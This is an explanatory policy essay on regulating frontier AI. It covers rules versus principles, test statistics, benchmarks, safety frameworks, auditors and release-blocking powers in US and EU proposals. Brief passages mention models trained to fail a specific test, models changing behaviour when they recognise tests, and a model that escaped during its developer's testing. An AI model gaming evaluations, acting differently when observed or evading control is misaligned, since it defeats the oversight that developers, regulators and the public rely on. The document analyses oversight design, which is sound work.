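| Security, including protection of model weights | Middle | National security experts can help, but details vary |
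| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI flaws | Software companies already have good practice |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards from other fields exist |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Experts disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checks on training data | Abstract | Nobody knows all the ways data can cause harm |

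They describe the framework as a coarse tool and are unsure where many of the practices belong. Still, the pattern makes sense. The practices that can take specific rules mostly involve giving someone information, while those that can't mostly involve making a model safe.

They therefore make three recommendations. Legislators should begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, with specific rules where practice already allows. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how developers apply these principles. Governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise so that the regime can move towards specific rules as good practice emerges.

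The advice depends on seven assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing; safety practices are immature; developers are best placed to improve those practices; developers' incentives diverge from the public interest; regulators lack expertise and information; regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules; and developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of these are wrong. The last assumption held for the handful of rich companies of 2024, but it will hold less well if cheaper computation brings smaller firms over a fixed threshold.

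American nuclear regulation went in the other direction, starting with detailed requirements and moving towards principles from the 1990s. It changed because the requirements had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island yet seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. The US military developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators understood it better than the industry did. With frontier AI, the expertise is mostly in the companies.

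### When the regulator is weak

The three parts of this advice only work together, but some cost far more than others. A legislature can write one sentence requiring developers to keep risk "acceptable". Hiring people who can judge whether developers comply takes money and years, and the government has to compete with the salaries of the companies it wants to regulate. If the legislature passes the requirement but neglects the hiring, the companies' lawyers will decide what "acceptable" means until a court disagrees, quite possibly after an accident.

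Judging is plausibly easier than drafting, since someone can spot a crack in a bridge without being able to design one, but it can still be hard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that before releasing a system, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. An official who can't rerun the tests behind a safety case will struggle to tell a sound argument from one that is merely confident, and will be under great pressure not to hold up a valuable product on a hunch.

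Weak regulators write bad rules too, so replacing principles with rules wouldn't solve this. But even a small office can check whether a developer filed its report on time, kept its test records for five years and let the auditors in, because none of these checks requires an opinion on whether the model is safe. Where the regulator is expected to be weak, the law should start with precise rules about reporting, records and access, which are also the rules that Schuett and colleagues consider ready. It can keep a general duty to control risk as a backstop for courts, or for the regulator once it becomes stronger. Such a law will be patchy, because its precise rules cover paperwork and only the vague general duty covers danger, but it will give the regulator the information it needs to improve.

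### One requirement written three ways

Suppose a legislature worries that a model could break into computer networks without human help. It could write any of these requirements.

| Form | Draft |
|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must reduce the risk that its model enables serious cyberattacks to an acceptable level before releasing it. |
| Process duty | Before releasing a model, a developer must test its ability to attack networks, record the methods and results, and have a senior officer decide in writing whether release is justified. |
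| Numerical rule | A developer must not release a model that completes the reference network attack in 50% or more of ten runs. |

A careless developer could comply with the principle by choosing a convenient comparison, arguing that its competitors' models are already good at hacking, that its own is only slightly better, and that the added risk is therefore acceptable. If every developer reasons this way about every release, the total danger keeps growing even though each release adds only a little. The principle's wording allows this argument, though an expert regulator might reject it.

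The process duty is easier to inspect because it requires only a complete file, but this also makes it weak. A developer could give two engineers an afternoon to run tests, and an officer could sign the form if they found nothing alarming. If they did find something alarming, the officer could write that commercial considerations justify release. The file would be complete in both cases, because the draft sets no minimum quality for the tests and no level of danger at which the officer has to refuse.

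The numerical rule removes that discretion, but it protects against only one attack. The model might complete every stage except guessing an administrator's password, and so score zero. A criminal who buys the password could then use the model for the other stages. The developer could also train the model to fail this particular simulation, much as Volkswagen designed its cars to pass a particular emissions test.

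A sensible law would combine a test-score threshold, a process duty and a principle. A high score, used with care, can trigger a duty to investigate further and add safeguards, but a low score shouldn't be treated as proof that a model is safe. The process duty needs a minimum standard of testing, and the principle can cover dangers that the tests miss.

### What ten runs can show

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated network attack. An older checkpoint (a saved version of the model) succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer one in 6 of 10. Under the numerical rule above, Anthropic could release the older checkpoint but not the newer one.

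But the rule should be about how often a model succeeds in general, which ten runs can estimate only roughly. Statisticians express the uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The exact interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Both include 50%, so neither result settles whether the model's true rate is above the 50% threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of ten-run tests, and six or more times in about 38%.

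The two results don't even show convincingly that the newer checkpoint is better. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but a regulator would need other evidence to say so.

A rule that ignores this will make many mistakes. If the cut-off is five successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% will fall below it about 17% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40% will reach it about 37% of the time.

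Drafters therefore have to decide whether the regulator or the developer has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show at the usual 95% confidence level that the rate is above 50%, it needs at least nine successes in ten runs. If the developer must show at the same level that the rate is below 50%, there can be at most one success. With two to eight successes, neither side can prove its case, so whichever has the burden of proof loses. Both Mythos results fall in that range. Who has the burden can matter more than whether the legislature sets the limit at 40% or 60%.

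More runs narrow the range. If a model's true success rate is 60%, a regulator needs roughly 150 runs to have about an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 50%.

Showing that a model rarely succeeds also takes many runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 runs without a success, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. If one run succeeds, the tester needs 93 runs in total. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a success. Ten runs without a success only rule out rates above about 26%.

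The law should also make developers report every run. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of no successes in ten runs. If its developer runs five batches of ten and submits only the one with the fewest successes, the chance of reporting none rises to 88%.

Even an accurately measured attack success rate of 5% may provide little safety. An attacker who can run the model 59 times, with a 5% chance each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks differ from this calculation because defenders may notice the early attempts. Still, a limit on the success rate per run makes sense only if the drafter has considered how many runs an attacker can make.

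### Why weak testing makes a model look safe

All these calculations assume that the tester got the model to perform as well as it could. If the tester did not, 59 failed runs are strong evidence only that the model fails when it is poorly equipped.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can use the same methods that improve models after release, such as better instructions, tools and further training. They can also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, keep notes and try again. Schuett and colleagues note that this work can greatly improve the capabilities that testers observe. Errors in testing tend to make models look safer than they are, because a weak effort can miss a real ability but no amount of effort can reveal one that the model doesn't have.

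They also point out that companies are better at elicitation than governments because their employees know which techniques work on their own models. This makes the drafter's job difficult, because the people best able to find a dangerous capability work for a company that profits if they don't find it.

One solution is for the requirement to define a model's capabilities as anything a skilled team could make it do with full access and a stated budget. The budget should reflect what attackers would be willing to spend, which may be very little for spam and a great deal for breaking into a bank. The team needs full access because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The developer would have to give testers its best internal tools, switch off the model's refusals, and record how much time and computation the tests used.

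The law can also penalize careless testing. A developer would face a penalty if it skipped the safeguards because its tests found no dangerous ability, and others later showed that the model had that ability within the stated budget. This would give developers a reason to test thoroughly, or to install the safeguards anyway when they are unsure. It would partly offset the incentive that any capability-based rule creates to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

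Another problem would remain even with a generous budget, because running a test more times doesn't stop a model from recognising it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

### Why a rule should not name a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring method. Benchmarks go out of date and contain mistakes, so naming one in a law has drawbacks, even though everybody can see the score.

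FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. A legislator who had chosen 50% in the summer of 2025 as the threshold for a distant future capability would have seen a model far exceed it 14 months later. Once several models score close to 100%, the benchmark can't distinguish between them or measure further progress.

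The two scores also come from different versions of the test. The first used 50 problems, and the second used a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The rise is too large for the corrections to plausibly explain, but a law based on the test would still have had to deal with them. Naming the original set would have made developers' duties depend on faulty questions, while naming the set "as amended" would have meant that a private organisation could change the scope of the law by editing the test.

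Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether models can fix real software bugs, can be too low or too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a rule that applies at a score of 90% might never cover a model that writes perfect code. The audit also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data, which can raise scores without any gain in skill. A regulator looking at a score of 80% couldn't tell which error was larger. According to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, no major developer adequately discloses how much its training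 data overlaps with its tests.

The law should describe the capability in words, such as breaking into a typical company network without human help, and leave the current tests to a separate document that is easier to change. Those tests should include some that developers haven't seen. Whoever chooses the tests will have real power, so the law has to specify who that is.

### What company frameworks leave undefined

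For now, most of the actual triggers are in the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. These include the general standard ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and a standard for medical devices.

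The frameworks tend not to define risk, whereas the medical standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. OpenAI explicitly uses "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's wording suggests something similar. Using marginal risk creates the loophole in the principle-based cyber requirement, because a baseline that includes competitors' latest models will rise with every release.

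Companies also rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic is among the most explicit, but it says only that its levels are loosely modelled on American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Frontier thresholds mostly describe frightening scenarios, so nobody can tell whether the fourth level for weapons risks represents the same danger as the fourth level for automated AI research.

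The most important gap for an inspector is between the test and the decision. The frameworks rely heavily on model evaluations, but they leave unclear how a result translates into the likelihood and severity of real harm. Companies that use several methods, such as automated tests and expert judgement, often don't explain how they combine them. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 10 simulated attacks. The framework may require stronger safeguards without showing that they reduce the risk to a tolerable level, or specifying what that level is.

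The comparison favours the frameworks in some respects. The standards are often abstract and weren't written with frontier models in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. The frameworks have useful features that general standards lack, including early warning signs that trigger deeper tests, and evaluations that give a model the scaffolding real users would probably build. Some companies may also record more internally than they publish. The frameworks have also changed since the comparison. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 version commits it to publishing risk reports with minimal redactions and showing fuller versions to outside reviewers.

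These gaps become a legal problem when a statute tells a company to follow its own framework. If the company promises a "holistic" assessment without explaining the word, as several do, an auditor can hardly find that it failed to carry one out. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could close much of the gap. The department could require each developer to define risk and its baseline, justify every threshold, and show how a given test result changes its estimate of the probability and size of the harm, so that an auditor could at least find an error.

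## Choosing who writes the standard and who checks compliance

If the Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for company frameworks, someone has to write them, and someone has to check whether companies meet them. Brundage writes in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that developers need standards that define what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives to follow them, and evidence that convinces outsiders they are following them.

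Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doesn't claim that the list is complete, but it helps find a proposal's weak point. Companies can treat even a precise standard as advice if there is no penalty for breaking it, while a large fine for breaking a vague standard will mostly lead to lawsuits. Precise standards and large fines both do little good if nobody outside the company can see what it did.

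### Four ways to write a standard

| Route | Who takes part | Time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body | National delegations, with many industry employees | Typically about three years, with a review every five | Voluntary until a law or contract refers to it |
| Government institute or agency | Officials, who consult companies and the public | The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for its first rules | Guidance is voluntary; a rule that a statute authorises is binding |
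| Code drafted by appointed experts | Independent chairs, who take comments from companies, academics and campaign groups | Just over nine months for the EU Code | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
| Industry group | Member companies | Whatever the members agree | None until a law or contract adopts it |

In the United States, according to O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, a formal standard usually starts with safety experts in the industry informally agreeing on good practice. A private standards body then turns some of that practice into a written standard by consensus, under rules on balanced membership and appeals. Congress or an agency may then pass a rule that refers to the standard, and international bodies try to reconcile the national versions. The European Union often works in the opposite order, passing a law in general terms and then asking standards bodies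 for the detail.

This process turns informal practices into precise text that a new company can adopt, and a standards body can usually revise its text faster than a legislature can amend a law. But O'Keefe and colleagues also list serious drawbacks: industry employees fill many of the seats, the bodies are private and not accountable to voters, and a single standard can cost hundreds of dollars to read. A commenter on their post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, adds that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else. That suits frontier AI poorly, because the leading companies are the ones whose conduct the law is meant to address.

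The biggest international body in the field is a joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. National delegations have equal votes, and the subcommittee works only on proposals that its members have approved. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares it with two smaller groupings. The full membership scores high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise, while a group of ten like-minded countries and the EU, working through their government safety institutes, scores the reverse. The paper proposes that the smaller group set safety thresholds for frontier models, because those depend on how much risk a society accepts, and that the wider one handle shared research methods. The scores are the paper's judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off is plausible.

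### The late European standards

The EU AI Act shows what can happen when a law depends on standards that don't exist yet. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Once the Commission has cited one of these harmonised standards in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

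The standards bodies missed their deadline of 30 April 2025, and by late 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without the standards that were supposed to explain how. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start.

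| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission requested the standards two months after GPT-4's release, and more than four and a half years will have passed between that request and the first of these duties. The standards bodies are only partly to blame, since businesses had lobbied for a delay and several governments were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the law. The Commission could also have written common specifications itself when the standards were late, but it proposed a postponement instead.

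None of this changed the duties on general-purpose models, which are a separate part of the Act and have applied since August 2025. Those duties, for which the EU used its Code of Practice, concern companies that train frontier models, while the high-risk duties concern businesses such as a bank that uses AI to approve loans.

The Commission's AI Office started work on the Code in September 2024. It appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on successive drafts, with extra workshops for model developers. The chairs published three drafts and, on 10 July 2025, a final text, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the member states then assessed the Code as adequate.

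The Code took a fraction of the time, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because its drafters were writing for a handful of rich companies while CEN and CENELEC had to cover thousands of products. The Code's chairs also didn't need consensus and could decide once they had heard the objections. That is probably the feature most worth copying, but it makes a lot depend on who appoints the chairs.

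### Government institutes and industry groups

A government institute can also decide without consensus. CAISSI, formerly CAISI, develops tests and guidance, but companies can ignore both. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to set standards for frontier models, with independent audits to confirm compliance. Her plan, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), is a list of principles and not yet a bill.

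The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the standards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this official would have 180 days to complete each of three sets of rules: the minimum requirements for company frameworks, the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the criteria for deciding when a modified model or framework needs fresh attention. The official would have to publish each proposal and consider public comments before finalising it.

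That timetable looks optimistic. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Frontier AI rules would need several definitions that are at least as hard to settle.

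Industry groups can move fastest because they need to satisfy only their members. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded, publishes descriptions of good practice. A newer body, the Appia Foundation, plans to turn international standards into criteria that an assessor can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a way to provide trust that is missing between companies, since one assessor could reuse another's findings. OpenAI helped found both bodies and also takes part in the ISO/IEC subcommittee and a NIST-led consortium.

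Competition law complicates this route, because companies that agree on release practices may also be agreeing not to compete. US law gives some protection to genuine standard-setting. OpenAI has asked for legal certainty that would let developers share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Khan thinks the precedents support sharing threat intelligence, since companies already exchange narrow technical data about cyberattacks, but give much less support to sharing the other two.

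### How much influence companies should have

Companies also have influence outside industry groups. In October 2026, Scale, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is.

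An open letter from ARI (2026), co-signed by groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urges senators to pass a law that empowers "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. One objection is that much of the expertise is inside the companies, so a government that refused their help would write worse rules.

Khan accepts the reply but still thinks the way companies contribute matters a great deal. She worries mainly about measurement. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on how to measure recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. Suppose a law requires extra security once AI does half of a company's research. If officials measure this by the share of code that AI writes, a company might pass the threshold this year. If they count only projects that AI finishes without human help, the same company might not reach it for years.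 A legislator could vote for the law without realising that the choice of measure determines whether it applies to anyone.

Khan would therefore have the public body publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them, and keep the final say over the text. These conditions are sensible and would cost little compared with building the expertise from nothing. They should also apply to standards that government adopts rather than writes. The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, so a practice that companies agree on among themselves could gain legal force without any official examining it closely. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could prevent that if they are issued first.

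### Following a framework and having a good one

Once a standard exists, an outside compliance auditor can check whether the company did what it promised in its framework, while an outside adequacy assessor can judge whether keeping those promises makes the model safe enough.

Suppose Company X promises to run a simulated cyberattack ten times before each release and record the results. It runs all ten, records that the model succeeded nine times, and releases the model. Company Y promises to run the attack 100 times and to hold back any model that succeeds more than twice. It stops after 95 runs with no successes and releases its model. A strict compliance auditor would pass X and fail Y, although Y's model is clearly less dangerous.

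The FRONTIER Act would weaken this effect, since its auditors only have to find that a company "substantially complied". But a company facing a compliance audit still has a reason to promise less. The audit is useful mainly when someone other than the company has set a decent minimum for what the framework contains.

| Method | What the checker examines | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Whether the company followed its framework | Once a year | A bad framework can pass |
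| Continuing assessment by an IVO | Whether the framework, management and safeguards reduce risk enough | Throughout the year | Depends on a vague idea of "enough" |
| Government testing before release | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Before each major release | Misses danger during development and internal use |

Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act both rely on annual audits. The federal bill would make large developers publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Only very large developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), which could see unredacted records at any time. No outsider would have to judge the frameworks of the other large developers, even though those companies are rich enough to build frontier models.

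Another weakness is that the audits are annual, so a company that releases a new model shortly after one could go most of a year before an auditor examines how it handled the release. An IVO avoids this gap because its oversight is ongoing. Government testing before release is better timed to protect the public, but it wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face hack, in which the model escaped during the company's own testing.

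OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), combines all three methods. It calls for annual compliance audits, government evaluation of the most capable models before release, and periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The assessors would look at internal deployments and security as well as public products. Khan points out that the company would still write the framework, write the public report and decide what to redact, while the auditor would check whether the company followed its framework but not whether the report was complete. She suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator, which could then settle disputes about what to withhold.

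Brundage would add whistleblowers, because disclosure and outside assessment will both miss things. If employees can report serious problems without being punished, a lack of reports is some evidence, though weak, that nothing flagrant is going on, and stronger protection makes that evidence better. Whistleblower protection is one of the cheaper parts of the system, and California already provides it in SB 53. Khan warns, though, that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", so an employee couldn't be sure which reports would be protected.

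### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In most of these proposals, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. An auditor who is too strict may lose the contract, and other developers may hear about it.

Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that tries to address the conflict of interest when AI laboratories pay their own evaluators. The draft isn't public, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the bill would let laboratories pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but evaluators could still fear losing next year's work over an unfavourable one, which is the larger problem.

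Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed the IVO model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than any statute could, and that officials can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. But competition could just as easily reward leniency, since the developer is the customer. Catastrophes are also too rare to expose bad verifiers. If a careless IVO approves a company that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, and the IVO's record will look excellent.

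Officials would have to judge verifiers on their work, for example by having a second team repeat a sample of their assessments. The FRONTIER Act would go part of the way by forbidding material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports and having Congress's audit office report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. Khan suggests rotating auditors and having somebody other than the developer select them. Independent selection seems the stronger fix. Developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the auditors, so the companies would still pay for audits but couldn't choose who does them.

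AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. That would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't change who pays them.

SB 813, also from 2025, would originally have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence if sued for injury or property damage. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. SB 813's approach is attractive because companies would seek certification without being forced to. But it also makes a lenient certifier much more valuable, since a careless company could buy protection from lawsuits by the people it harms. A safer version would let courts treat the certificate as evidence of care without making it decisive.

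OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" but doesn't explain how courts should treat compliance. Khan considers this the least developed provision and the one the others depend on, since audits only detect failures and something else has to penalise them. Brundage prefers federal fines for breaking a specific set of standards, along with some reward for companies that honestly report mistakes. He would also use private pressure, such as insurers that charge safer companies less and customers that refuse to buy from companies without an audit. Using several sources of pressure makes it harder for the industry to capture them all. The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Khan considers its purchasing rules one of the more enforceable tools, though they too require a recognised test, which doesn't exist yet.

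### Whether the government should test models itself

There are also too few qualified auditors to hire. Khan points out that governments normally license private assessors when they have too many products to check, as the US government does with cloud computing services. Frontier AI has roughly five leading developers, so a government team could assess all of them, and it wouldn't depend on them for its income. It could also use classified information about weapons to recognise when a model is giving dangerous help.

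Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, made a similar argument in November. MeriTalk reported that he thinks outside testers are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

But the government hardly has a team. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned a few months later, and CAISI has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research.

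More money would help CAISI. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for it, ten times its present budget. If five developers split the whole cost, each would pay $20 million. A company that only just qualified as very large under the FRONTIER Act would be spending at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so its share would be at most about 0.6% of that spending. The pay gap with the companies is still the harder problem, and faster hiring rules wouldn't close it. Many recruits would come from the developers and some would go back, so Khan wants cooling-off periods and rules that keep officials away from their former employers' models.

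More money wouldn't guarantee independence, because a government assessor would still depend on whoever is in office, just as a private assessor depends on its client. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a separate report that three senior officials would move there. Some people think this could bring the institute more influence and money. But a president who has promised to veto AI rules could also suppress unwelcome findings, and nobody outside would know if the institute publishes nothing.

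Using both government and private assessors makes sense, with each doing different work. An aide to Cantwell suggested to Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons may need national security expertise, while private testers might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The government could also spend part of a small budget repeating some private assessments. This requires far fewer people than doing every assessment itself, and it would give private assessors a reason to be careful.

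### Who may stop a release

American proposals differ most on what happens when an assessor concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | None; CAISI evaluates and recommends | A statutory deadline for CAISI, after which the developer may release |
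| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of three listed causes | Not reported |
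| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA), through its recommendations | Failure to implement those recommendations | 30 days, with up to 30 more, after which the developer may release |

None of these is law. The blueprint is a company's policy paper, and Anthropic's draft had no sponsor when its existence became public in October. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, so it will expire in January, along with the FRONTIER Act, unless Congress passes it. The current arrangement, under the executive order of June 2026, is voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licences or preclearance.

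Suppose that during testing, an assessor finds that a new model gives serious help with making a chemical weapon. The developer thinks its filters will block such requests and wants to release the model.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend stronger safeguards. The developer could release the model anyway, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Khan describes this as a government red team (testers who try to make a system misbehave) with a disclosure requirement. She thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a disaster.

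Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would not be running a test. If the developer was very large, its IVO might find the problem. An IVO that considered the risk imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If a final order followed directly, the two orders could together last up to 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost the company up to $10 million per violation per day.

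The Secretary's power would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. A model that could help a terrorist might be on the market for years before one tries to use it. If the Secretary can act only once an attack is close, the order will usually come too late, but the power is much broader than it looks if the threat counts as imminent whenever such help is available. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, which would be a better solution than interpreting "imminent" broadly.

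Anthropic's draft would be even harder to use. According to CNA, evaluators would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The three causes listed in the draft are a biological weapon, a cyberattack, and a model evading its developer's control. A chemical weapon isn't among them, so in this example the judge might have no power to act. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

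This is narrower than Anthropic's public position seemed to be. Khan describes its June framework as a testing regime, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail the tests. According to CNA, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

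The American AI Security Act comes closest to making release depend on a government review. The NSA would assess the model's ability to assist cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological attacks, and the developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before release. The review seems designed for weapons and hacking, so it might do less about the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

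A group of senators has discussed a middle option, which would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

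Even without these powers, the federal government has already stopped frontier models. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department and official from suspending a model. The company plainly has an interest in that clause, but the public also has an interest in having one known procedure that ends before a judge. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version of the clause, which makes its emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons.

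### Delay and missed deadlines

Even a review that goes well delays a model's benefits. A model that finds flaws in software can help hospitals and banks repair them, so a two-month wait leaves those flaws open longer. The delays add up if every small update needs a new review. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a changed model has to go back to CAISI, and it wants developers to remain free to share models with trusted testers in the meantime.

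Both requests are reasonable. A 60-day review needn't add 60 days to the schedule, because the government can test a model while the developer is still running its own tests. A law could also let vetted defenders use a cyber model before the public can. Delay would still have drawbacks, but these measures offer options between immediate release and a two-month ban.

The rule on missed deadlines is harder to defend. Both the blueprint and the American AI Security Act would let developers release a model if the government doesn't finish reviewing it on time. Suppose five developers submit models on the same day to an agency with two testing teams, each of which needs 30 days per model. After 30 days, the agency will have reviewed two models, and without an extension the other three could be released unreviewed. Extending the deadline to 60 days would let it review two more, but the fifth could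 still be released without a completed review, however dangerous it is. A president who dislikes the reviews could produce the same result by leaving the agency short of staff.

Khan objects that the rule removes the check when the agency is busiest. The counterargument is that an agency with no deadline could block a product forever by doing nothing, leaving no decision that anyone could challenge in court. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, but the American AI Security Act already has one, and it only delays the problem by a month. A better default would allow a limited release to vetted users when time runs out, and require the agency to give a judge written reasons for blocking a wider release. The review period should also start only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need, or companies could use up the time by sending documents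 slowly.

### Building the system in the right order

OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws such as SB 53 with a federal system that depends on methods nobody has developed. Congress can displace state laws on the day a federal act takes effect, but it would need longer to create trained auditors, agreed measurements and a functioning testing agency. There might be no working rules for a few years in between. Khan considers this the most serious practical danger in the blueprint.

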